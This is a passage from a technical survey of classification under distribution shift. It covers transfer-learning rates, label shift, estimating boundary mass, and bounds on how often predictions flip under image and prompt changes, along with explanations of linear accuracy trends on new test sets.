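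Reeve and colleagues estimate η_P from the source data with nearest neighbours, then use ERM on the target data to choose the cells and the threshold in each. The target data therefore have to determine only a few numbers instead of a whole function. If η_P were known exactly and there were a single cell, the excess risk from choosing the threshold would be of order n_Q^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) up to a logarithm, whatever the dimension of the inputs. The full method is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, and it requires smoothness and a margin condition only for the target. Because the model is more general, the rate is slower than with a shared boundary.

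Wang and Ning (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift*, model only how the decision boundary moves, without assuming any other relation between η_P and η_Q. They assume that translating, rotating or otherwise transforming the region where the source's Bayes rule predicts 1 gives the corresponding target region, up to a distance δ. The kind of transformation is known, and its p parameters must be estimated. They train a support vector machine (SVM) on the source and use half of the target data to find the transformation that gives the fewest mistakes. They use the other half to choose between the transformed classifier, the original one and an SVM trained only on target data. Choosing among these three limits the loss of accuracy if the assumed transformation is wrong.

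Their bound for the transformed classifier has three terms. Write α_P and α_Q for the margin exponents on source and target, and E_P for the bound on the excess risk of the source SVM on its own distribution. Up to constants, the terms are

E_P^(α_P/(1+α_P)) + δ^b + (p log n_Q / n_Q)^((1+α_Q)/(2+α_Q)).

The first term has the exponent that converts excess risk into disagreement with the Bayes rule. The method needs this conversion because it transforms the learned region, which must therefore be correct on the source even where mistakes add little excess risk. This makes a cubic η_P a poor source. In the second term, the mass near the boundary, weighted by |2η_Q − 1|, grows as the b-th power of the distance from the boundary, with b = 2 in the running example. The third term is the error in estimating the transformation.

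Wang and Ning need a separate margin condition for each distribution because a transformation of the boundary does not determine how steeply η crosses 1/2. For example, the source could be the running example, while the target's η could have a jump at x = 0.3. In simulations that translated or rotated the boundary, sometimes with added noise, their method beat earlier transfer methods in most settings. These tests favoured the method because the true transformation belonged to the family it searched.

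### Label shift moves the threshold

When only the proportions of the labels change, the relation between η_P and η_Q is known up to one number. Label shift multiplies the odds of label 1 at every input by the same factor k, so η_Q(x) is at least 1/2 when

k · η_P(x) / (1 − η_P(x)) ≥ 1, or equivalently η_P(x) ≥ 1/(1 + k).

If the share of label 1 falls from 50% to 20%, its odds fall from 1 to 1/4, so k = 1/4. The best rule for the target therefore predicts 1 only when η_P(x) is at least 0.8. In the running example, this moves the boundary from x = 0 to x = 0.6, the mirror image of the earlier shift to 80%.

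The accuracy of a fixed classifier changes by an amount that we can calculate without a margin condition. Let a be its accuracy on examples with label 1 and b its accuracy on those with label 0. Label shift leaves both unchanged, so

accuracy on Q − accuracy on P = (π_Q − π_P)(a − b),

where π_P and π_Q are the shares of label 1. A classifier with a = 90% and b = 60% falls from 75% to 66% accuracy when the share of label 1 falls from 50% to 20%. In the running example, a and b are equal, which is why the old rule stays 75% accurate.

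For the excess risk of a classifier trained for the target, the margin condition has to hold at the new threshold. Near η_P = 0.8, a change of 0.64t in η_P corresponds to a change of about t in η_Q. The density ratio of the inputs is also bounded in this case, between 0.4 and 1.6. The target therefore has margin exponent α if

P(0 < |η_P(X) − 0.8| ≤ t) ≤ C t^α,

possibly with a different constant. The original condition at 1/2 does not imply this. Suppose that η_P is 0.2 on half of the source inputs and 0.8 on the other half, a hard margin. After the shift to 20% positives, the second group makes up 32% of the target, and its labels are exact coin tosses. If the true share of label 1 is slightly above or below 20%, the best prediction for all of these inputs changes. A learner that misjudges the share slightly may therefore disagree with the Bayes rule on about a third of the target, though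 at little cost in accuracy.

The same applies to a trained model whose score is the log odds. A histogram with few scores near 0 is relevant to the old threshold. For a target with 20% positives, the threshold is log 4, or about 1.39, so the scores near that value matter instead.

The learner usually doesn't know the target's class proportions and has to estimate them. Lipton and colleagues proposed a method that does this without target labels. It measures how often a preliminary classifier predicts 1 on the target, and compares this with how often the classifier predicts 1 for each label on the source. In the running example, the rule "predict 1 when x is at least 0" predicts 1 for 75% of the source examples with label 1 and 25% of those with label 0. If it predicts 1 for 35% of target inputs, the share of label 1 in the target must be (0.35 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 20%. The method works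 with any preliminary classifier that predicts 1 at different rates for the two labels.

Maity and colleagues prove that a plug-in classifier based on this method attains the minimax rate. They assume that the density of inputs within each class has smoothness β ≤ 1, that neither label is too rare, and that the target satisfies the strong density assumption and the margin condition, with αβ ≤ d. The minimax excess risk is then, up to constants,

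[ n^(−β/(2β+d)) + n_Q^(−1/2) ]^(1+α),

where n = n_P if the target examples have no labels and n = n_P + n_Q if they do. The bracket is the error in the estimate of η_Q, and its power 1 + α is the one from the start of this section. The first term comes from estimating the two class densities, and the second from estimating the single number π_Q.

A source label is therefore as useful as a target label, provided there are enough target inputs to estimate π_Q. For β = 1 and d = 2, a thousand unlabelled target inputs are enough to make full use of a million labelled source examples, ignoring constants. Labelling those thousand inputs would hardly help, since it would add only 0.1% to the data for estimating the class densities.

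### Training on a mixture of source and target

In practice, many teams simply train on both datasets together, perhaps giving one of them more weight. Let u be the total weight of the source and 1 − u that of the target. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, analyse how a small error on this mixture translates into an error on the target. At each input, they compare how strongly the mixture and the target favour the target's best label. With p_P and p_Q for the input densities, the ratio is

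V(x) = (1 − u) + u · [p_P(x)(2η_P(x) − 1)] / [p_Q(x)(2η_Q(x) − 1)].

Where V(x) is positive, the mixture and the target have the same best label, and a mistake adds V(x) times as much excess risk on the mixture as on the target. Where V(x) is negative, the source outweighs the target, and the mixture's best label is the opposite of the target's.

Suppose we know only that a classifier's excess risk on the mixture is at most t. In the worst case, it is wrong wherever V(x) is zero or negative, which adds nothing to its mixture excess. Its other mistakes, which account for all of t, fall where V(x) is positive but smallest, because mistakes there do the most harm on the target per unit of mixture excess. Chen and Feng's exact risk conversion is the total harm on the target from these two sets of mistakes. They prove it for the hinge loss, which SVMs minimise, and the excess hinge loss is never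 smaller than the excess risk. For every t, some score attains the bound, so the mixture excess alone cannot give a better guarantee.

In one example, the source and target have equal weight in the mixture and the same inputs. If the source has three times the target's signal 2η_Q − 1, V is 2 everywhere. If it has half the signal with the opposite sign, V is 1/4. Both mixtures have the same Bayes rule as the target, but an excess hinge loss of 0.05 on the mixture guarantees an excess of at most 0.025 on the target with the first source, and only 0.20 with the second. If the second source has a weight above 2/3, the mixture's Bayes rule reverses every label. Pooling 50 target examples with 1,000 source examples gives the source a weight of 95%.

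The mixture also has its own margin exponent. Suppose the source has the same inputs and boundary as the target, and |2η_P − 1| = |2η_Q − 1|^ζ with ζ < 1. The mixture's signal is then at least u|2η_Q − 1|^ζ, so it can be below z only where |2η_Q − 1| is below (z/u)^(1/ζ). The margin condition on the target limits the share of such inputs to a constant times (z/u)^(α/ζ), so the mixture has exponent α/ζ instead of α. Mixing the running example equally with the square-root source raises the exponent from 1 to 2, and the share of inputs with a label probability within 0.05 of 1/2 falls from 10% to 3%. One term in the bound on the SVM's error then improves from N^(−2/3) to N^(−3/4), where N is an effective sample size. The conversion loses nothing because V is at least 1 everywhere.

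A large exponent on the mixture does not guarantee accuracy on the target. If the source has 95% of the weight and its signal is the exact opposite of the target's, the mixture's signal is −0.9 times the target's. The mixture is then almost as easy to learn as the target, but its Bayes rule is wrong everywhere on the target. Chen and Feng observed a milder version of this with a spiral boundary, 50 target examples and 1,000 source examples. When they rotated the source boundary by 135 degrees, SVMs trained on the pooled data repeatedly made the same mistakes in the same regions. Cross-validation on the target excluded the source data in all 100 runs.

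The conversion depends on η_P and η_Q, which are unknown, so a team cannot simply compute it to choose u. For a class of problems with flat boundaries, Chen and Feng prove how well any method can do. The inputs are uniform on a ball, and the target's signal is proportional to the distance from a plane through the centre, up to a factor that depends only on the distance from the centre. The source's signal has a component of strength s > 0 in the target's direction and a component of size τ, the tilt, at right angles to it. The minimax excess risk on the target is then, up to constants,

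1 / [ n_Q + s² / (1/n_P + τ²) ].

With s = 1 and τ = 0.1, a thousand source examples are as useful as about 91 target examples, and a million are as useful as about 100. More source data cannot raise that number above s²/τ² = 100, because the learner doesn't know in which direction the source boundary is tilted. This limit agrees with the bound 2Cε^(1+α) for α = 1. A tilt of 0.1 gives the source's Bayes rule an excess risk of order 0.01 on the target, and a rule learned from 100 target examples has an excess risk of the same order.

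Chen and Feng also construct a method that comes within a logarithmic factor of this rate without knowing s or τ. The method trains a weighted SVM, checks it against separate target data, and falls back on an SVM trained on the target alone if the check fails. Its rate is never worse than the target-only rate by more than a logarithmic factor, whatever the source. They have no efficient way to carry out the check, and their experiments use cross-validation instead. They leave open whether the logarithmic factor is necessary.

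Chen and Feng's last theorem concerns a source whose labels are usually wrong for the target. Reversing the labels would make this source very useful, but an SVM with nonnegative weights on the original labels cannot reverse them. If every label in both samples is wrong for the target, the SVM predicts the wrong label however it weights them. When there are at least twice as many source as target examples, the best worst-case risk of such SVMs is exponentially larger than that of the best method overall. Both risks can be tiny, though. With 20 source examples and 10 target examples, the theorem's lower bound on the SVM's worst-case excess risk is only about 0.0000002. With a single target example, the bound is 0.045, so the limitation matters mainly when there are almost no target labels.

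## Measuring boundary mass and comparing it with observed accuracy drops

The bounds on how often a fixed classifier changes its predictions depend on F(t), the share of inputs with a score within t of zero. Anyone who can run the classifier can estimate F(t), but the Tsybakov condition is much harder to check because it concerns label probabilities that nobody observes.

### Estimating F(t) from held-out examples

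To estimate F(t), we run the classifier on n source examples held out from training and record |g(x)| for each. With more than two classes, we record the gap between the two highest scores instead. The estimate of F(t) is the share of examples whose recorded value is at most t, and plotting it against t gives a cumulative curve. The examples don't need labels. Using training examples would make the estimate too small, because training pushes their scores away from the boundary.

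The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the sampling error of the whole curve. With probability at least 1 − p, the estimate differs from F(t) by no more than

√( log(2/p) / (2n) )

at every t simultaneously. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence this is 0.0136, or about ±1.4 percentage points. Since the band covers every t, we can look at the curve first and choose t afterwards. For a single t chosen in advance, an ordinary confidence interval is narrower. If 3% of the examples are within t of zero, it is about ±0.3 points.

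### Bounding flips with paired inputs

Suppose a team photographs 2,000 objects with its camera in both the old and the new position and records how far the score moves for each pair. The displacement bound limits the share of flipped predictions to F(t) plus the share of scores that move by more than t.

In the earlier example these shares were 3% and 1%, which gave a bound of 4%. If they are estimates from 10,000 held-out scores and 2,000 pairs, the bands are ±1.4 and ±3.0 points, and the bound becomes 3 + 1.4 + 1 + 3.0 = 8.4%. The bound uses only the upper edge of each band, and the true share exceeds each edge with a probability of at most 2.5%, so the 8.4% bound holds with 95% confidence.

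The team could also count the flips. If ten of the 2,000 predictions flipped, the upper confidence limit on the flip rate would be about 0.9%, far below 8.4%. Counting is better whenever the pairs are representative of the shift. The bound is more useful when the team has no such pairs but knows roughly how far scores can move, or when it wants to know what would happen if the movement doubled.

### Why the exponent is harder to check than the curve

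The exponent α describes how F(t) behaves as t approaches zero, where there are few examples. One way to estimate α is from the ratio F(2t)/F(t), which equals 2^α under an exact power law. If the score is uniform between −1 and 1, then F(t) = t and α = 1. In that case, 10,000 examples give α to within about 0.06 at t = 0.1. At t = 0.001, only about ten of them fall within t of zero, and the error is about 0.6.

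Changes to the distribution that are too small to detect can move α from 1 to 0 or ∞ while barely changing F(0.1). If no input had a score within 0.0001 of zero, α would be infinite. If 0.01% of inputs had a score of exactly zero, no positive α would satisfy the condition, because F(t) would include those inputs at every t. A sample of 10,000 from the original distribution has a 37% chance of containing no score within 0.0001 of zero, and a sample from the distribution with ties has the same chance of containing no tie. The same data could therefore come from a distribution with α equal to 0, 1 or ∞.

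The original condition also depends on η, which is unobserved. Estimating η to within 0.05 at a single input would take about 400 independent labels for that input, and most datasets have one. With one label per input, a sample from the running example, whose margin exponent is 1, looks just like a sample from a distribution whose exponent is ∞. In that second distribution, the input determines the label, but the labels alternate on a scale much finer than the gaps between examples. Only an assumption such as smoothness can rule it out. Calibration does not solve the problem, since a calibrated score can differ from η at every input.

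Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, avoid the margin condition. They argue that it often fails, for example when η_Q is exactly 1/2 with positive probability, and that it is hard to verify without target labels. They use labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and assume that the density of inputs within each label changes by a factor h(x) that is the same for every label. Label shift is the special case where h(x) = 1.

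Exact ties are a problem only for the version of the condition that counts them, and Audibert and Tsybakov's version excludes them. The lack of target labels is a more serious problem, but not the only one. Under Lang and Liu's assumption, the source labels and the unlabelled target inputs determine η_Q. If an estimate of η_Q is within ε of the truth everywhere, the true boundary mass at t, counting ties, lies between the estimated masses at t − ε and t + ε. The boundary mass can therefore be measured at scales well above ε, but α cannot. Lang and Liu's assumption is itself hard to verify without target labels. To check it on Alzheimer's disease data, they used the target patients' diagnoses.

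The objection does not apply to the flips of a fixed classifier, for which we need only F(t) at the relevant scale, not α. Here F describes the score, which is observable, and t is about the size of the change in the score. The earlier bound on excess risk for plug-in classifiers also doesn't require α, but it does require the share of inputs with η within ε of 1/2, and η is not directly observable. Claims about how fast excess risk falls as data accumulate do require α, because the relevant scale then shrinks towards zero.

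### Mild changes to images

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured both margins and score changes for image classifiers. Their margin γ(x) is the gap between the two highest logits, which are the scores that a softmax function converts into probabilities. If Δ is the vector of changes in all the logits, a prediction can flip only if

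γ(x) ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

This inequality follows from the earlier condition for a flip with more than two labels, because no difference between two entries of Δ exceeds √2 times the length of Δ. It is exact when only two logits change, by equal and opposite amounts. With ten labels whose logits change independently by similar amounts, the right-hand side is about three times the typical change in the difference between two logits, so the inequality often holds without a flip.

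The main tests used seven networks pretrained on ImageNet, four convolutional and three transformers. Kalita and Singh trained only a new final layer on each of four datasets, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (everyday objects), Intel-Scene (landscapes and buildings) and OCTMNIST (retinal scans). They ran each network on each dataset with three random seeds, for a total of 84 runs. In every run they applied six mild changes to 1,000 test images and used another 1,000 for calibration. The table shows the results for the convolutional networks on two datasets.

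| Change | Average distance moved, CIFAR-10 | Predictions flipped, CIFAR-10 | Predictions flipped, retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 15.2 | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| 10% brighter | 19.1 | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| Slight random noise | 2.6 | 6.1% | 21.9% |
| 10% more contrast | 7.6 | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Slight blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression | 9.3 | 21.7% | 2.3% |

How far a shift moves images is a poor guide to how many predictions it flips. Compression moves CIFAR-10 images half as far as brightening does but flips almost eight times as many predictions. A bound based on input distance and a single Lipschitz constant can't capture this difference, so it is better to measure the change in the model's scores directly.

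Kalita and Singh also compared several bounds on flips that differ in how much information they use about the score changes in the calibration set. The averages below are for the convolutional networks on all four datasets.

| What the bound uses | Average bound on the flip rate |
|---|---|
| The largest score change | 59.9% |
| The average score change | 48.4% |
| The average squared score change | 38.8% |
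| The whole distribution of score changes | 22.9% |
| The same, with an allowance for sampling error | 26.8% |
| Observed flip rate | 5.4% |

The bound based on the largest score change is the boundary mass at that distance. It is eleven times the observed rate because few scores change that much. Using the whole distribution of score changes reduces the bound to about four times the observed rate, or five with the allowance for sampling error. These last two bounds assume that scores of images with small margins don't change more than others, and the allowance for sampling error doesn't cover violations of this assumption. The assumption was reasonable here, since the correlation between margin and score change was almost zero for the convolutional networks.

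They also derive a certificate for individual images. For each calibration image, they compute the largest value of √2‖Δ‖ over the six changes. With 1,000 calibration images and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest of these values. A new image receives a certificate if its margin exceeds the threshold. If the calibration and test images are exchangeable, the probability that an image has a certificate and still flips is at most 5%.

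The guarantee held in all 84 runs, and the highest rate of certified flips was 0.3%. But on average only 23% of images received a certificate, ranging from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10. The boundary mass, or share of images with margins below the threshold, was about 77%, so the bound on the share of images that any of the changes could flip is 77% + 5% = 82%. The certificate is therefore more useful for identifying safe images than for bounding the overall flip rate.

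The study mainly tested whether a prediction's stability under such changes helps to detect errors, and found that it mostly did not. For the convolutional networks, a random correct prediction had a higher softmax confidence than a random wrong one 87.6% of the time, and a higher consistency score 81.9% of the time. Among images with similar margins, the size of the score change predicted errors hardly better than chance (51.5%). Mild changes shifted the scores of correct and incorrect predictions by similar amounts, and the margin largely determined which predictions flipped.

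### Changes to the wording and format of prompts

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, studied prompt changes that preserve meaning. They used three open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, on classification tasks where the first generated token gives the answer. Some changes affected only the prompt template's format. Others added typing errors, markup or characters that look the same to a human reader. For each task they took 200 examples and made 200 altered versions of each.

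The table shows how much of their original balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over labels) the models lost. The last two columns show the share of examples for which a margin certificate guaranteed a correct answer on at least 90% of altered prompts, before and after a correction described below.

| Model and type of change | Accuracy lost, relative to the original | Certified | Certified after correction |
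|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, format | 26.2% | 7.9% | 17.4% |
| Olmo, format | 16.7% | 8.9% | 36.4% |
| Qwen, format | 17.9% | 9.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama, text | 21.3% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo, text | 26.9% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen, text | 2.8% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

These losses show that harmless-looking changes can lower scores substantially, but they are not typical of all tasks, because Zhou and colleagues selected tasks on which the changes lowered performance by more than 1%. The large losses seem to contradict the earlier finding by Sutton and colleagues that random noise rarely flips predictions in high dimensions. Zhou and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the features relevant to each task vary mainly in four or five directions. In five dimensions, a random movement has about 45% of its length in any given direction, compared with about 2% in the space of CIFAR-10 images.

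They separate the average score change from the scatter around it. If altered prompts lower a score by 0.5 on average, every answer with a margin below 0.5 is at risk even when the scatter is tiny. The average change is partly predictable from the model's features, so they fit a linear function to predict it and subtract the prediction from the score. This correction requires original and altered prompts but not their correct answers. For format changes, it recovered an average of 93% of the accuracy loss for Qwen, 68% for Olmo and 20% for Llama, though Llama's results varied very widely between tasks. The correction also lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts by between 1% and 16% on average.

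The certificates use the margin towards the correct answer, so they generally require labels. An example qualifies if its margin exceeds the average loss of margin by enough to allow for variation in that loss. The figures in the table use Chebyshev's inequality, which requires 3.2 standard deviations for a 90% guarantee, but 1.3 would be enough if the score changes were Gaussian. This helps explain why so few examples qualify even though the models keep most of their accuracy. Balanced accuracy was close to 100% on altered versions of the certified examples.

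### New test sets for the same task

In the experiments on images and prompts, researchers can measure how far each altered input's score moved from the original's, but a newly collected dataset has no such pairs. In 2018 Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar asked whether years of work on the same CIFAR-10 test images had made models look better than they were. They repeated the original procedure to collect about 2,000 new images, then tested existing models on them. They later did the same for ImageNet.

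Mania and Sra (2020) summarise the results in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for 30 CIFAR-10 models and by 11 to 14 points for 66 ImageNet models. The studies found no overfitting to the old images and attributed the fall to small differences between the old and new data. More surprisingly, the models lay close to a straight line when their accuracy on the new data was plotted against their accuracy on the old data.

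In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues found similar trends for many other shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for images of tissue from different hospitals. More recently, Kalita and Singh compared 13 networks with new final layers for CIFAR-10. The networks ranked almost identically by accuracy on clean and corrupted images (rank correlation 0.99). This agrees with the older trend, but a rank correlation doesn't establish that the relation is linear.

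### A Gaussian model of margins

A simple model links these trends to boundary mass. Let m be the signed margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest other score, so that a prediction is correct when m is positive. Suppose that m has a Gaussian distribution on the source, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The accuracy is then Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. If the shift lowers every margin by s standard deviations,

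accuracy on Q = Φ( Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) − s ).

The table shows the effect of s = 0.5. The last column is the boundary mass at the distance that the margins move.

| Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Fall, in percentage points | Share of source margins within σ/2 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63.4% | 16.6 | 27.6% |
| 90% | 78.3% | 11.7 | 18.0% |
| 95% | 87.4% | 7.6 | 11.0% |
| 99% | 96.6% | 2.4 | 3.2% |

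The fall in accuracy is the share of correct predictions with margins below σ/2. The boundary mass is somewhat larger because it also includes errors near the boundary, which remain errors after the shift. More accurate models lose fewer points because fewer of their margins are near zero, although their error rates grow by a larger factor. The constant C explains these differences, since the exponent α is 1 in every row. Measured in standard deviations, C is about ten times as large at 80% accuracy as at 99%.

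The function Φ⁻¹ is called the probit. If s is the same for all models, plotting the probit of target accuracy against the probit of source accuracy gives a straight line with slope 1. If the shift also multiplies the standard deviation of the margins by τ, the slope is 1/τ. A value of s = 0.37 would lower accuracy by 11 to 15 points for every model with source accuracy between 28% and 83%, which is close to the reported range for ImageNet.

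This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. We can give any continuous distribution of margins a Gaussian shape by stretching the scale without moving zero, and for a single model some value of s reproduces any fall in accuracy. The substantive assumption is that the same s applies to different models, and boundary mass does not explain why it should.

### Similar models as an explanation of the trends

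Mania and Sra explain the linear trends without using margins, starting from the observation that different models tend to make mistakes on the same images. For each pair of models, they calculate how often the less accurate one is right when the other is wrong. If two models with accuracies of 60% and 70% erred independently, this would happen on 18% of images. Among the 66 ImageNet models, the rate was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three-quarters of pairs.

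If a more accurate model gets right everything that a less accurate one does, the difference between their accuracies is the share of images that only the better model gets right. If moving to the target multiplies each such share by about the same factor, the points lie close to a line with that factor as its slope. Mania and Sra therefore assume that these shares, and similar ones for every three models, don't change too much. On ImageNet, the new shares were between 0.69 and 1.38 times the old ones, give or take less than one percentage point.

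For three perfectly ordered models with source accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, these limits keep the middle model within 5.5 points of the line through the other two. If the models erred independently, the middle one could be 16.3 points from the line under the same limits. Similarity alone does not keep models near a line either, since three perfectly ordered models with the same source accuracies could have target accuracies of 50%, 90% and 90% under a large shift.

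Their theory doesn't explain the size of the accuracy drop. It doesn't limit changes in the share of images that all the models get right or all get wrong, because such changes move every point up or down by the same amount. The Gaussian model relates the drop to the distribution of margins, but it assumes the common s.

Both accounts can be true at once. Suppose each image has a difficulty D, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and a model's margin on that image is μ − D, where μ differs between models. A more accurate model then correctly classifies every image that a less accurate one does. If the target images are harder by s on average, every model's average margin also falls by s.

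The quality of the fit doesn't settle which account is better. For the ImageNet models, a straight line through the raw accuracies misses by up to 4.4 points, while a line through their probits misses by up to 1 point. This favours the Gaussian formula over a simple line. But two joined line segments fit the raw accuracies almost as well as the probit line does (R² of 0.997 versus 0.998), and Mania and Sra show that their assumptions also allow such a bend.

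A better test would use models with similar accuracies but very different mistakes. The Gaussian model predicts that they stay on the line if their margins shift by the same s. Mania and Sra's theory does not guarantee this, so their explanation would gain support if these models scattered. Corrupted images would allow another test because each can be paired with its clean original. Researchers could measure the average change in margin for each model, divide it by the standard deviation, and check whether the result is the same for all models. The new ImageNet images have no such pairs, so s has to be estimated from the accuracies it is meant to explain.

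CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, could also help distinguish between the accounts. Mania and Sra describe it as the only model at the time with improved robustness on the new ImageNet images. They guess that its mistakes differ from those of earlier models, but leave the analysis to future work. The Gaussian model can represent CLIP with a smaller s, but doesn't explain why s would be smaller.

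### Predicting target accuracy from confidence

A team with one model and no target labels can try to predict target accuracy from the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own prediction. The simplest estimate is the average confidence on the target. Average thresholded confidence instead chooses a threshold so that the share of source examples with confidence below it equals the source error rate. It then estimates the target error rate as the share of target examples below the same threshold. With two labels, these shares are boundary masses, so the method chooses t so that F_P(t) equals the source error rate and estimates the target error rate as F_Q(t).

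Kalita and Singh tested both methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The estimated accuracy was off by an average of 4.9 percentage points with the threshold method and 9.1 with average confidence. When the threshold method used their consistency score instead of confidence, the error rose to 12.4 points. The results depend heavily on the type of shift. In a separate test with 14 networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 points on images with added noise. A team without target labels can't tell from the confidences alone whether its own shift is of this kind.

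Label shift caused another failure, in which predictions were stable but wrong. In the OCTMNIST training data, only 8% of the scans show drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, but the four classes are equally common in the test data. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong predictions for them were as stable under mild changes as its other predictions. Adjusting the scores for the true class proportions raised the average recognition rate for drusen across the networks tested from 14% to 53%.

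To check the cause, Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the bird and cat images from the CIFAR-10 training data and kept the test data balanced. Accuracy fell from 86% to 75%, and the network recognised only 9% of birds and cats. Yet mild changes to the bird and cat test images left its prediction unchanged 82% of the time. As with the confidently wrong group in the earlier reweighting example, a low flip rate did not reveal the errors.
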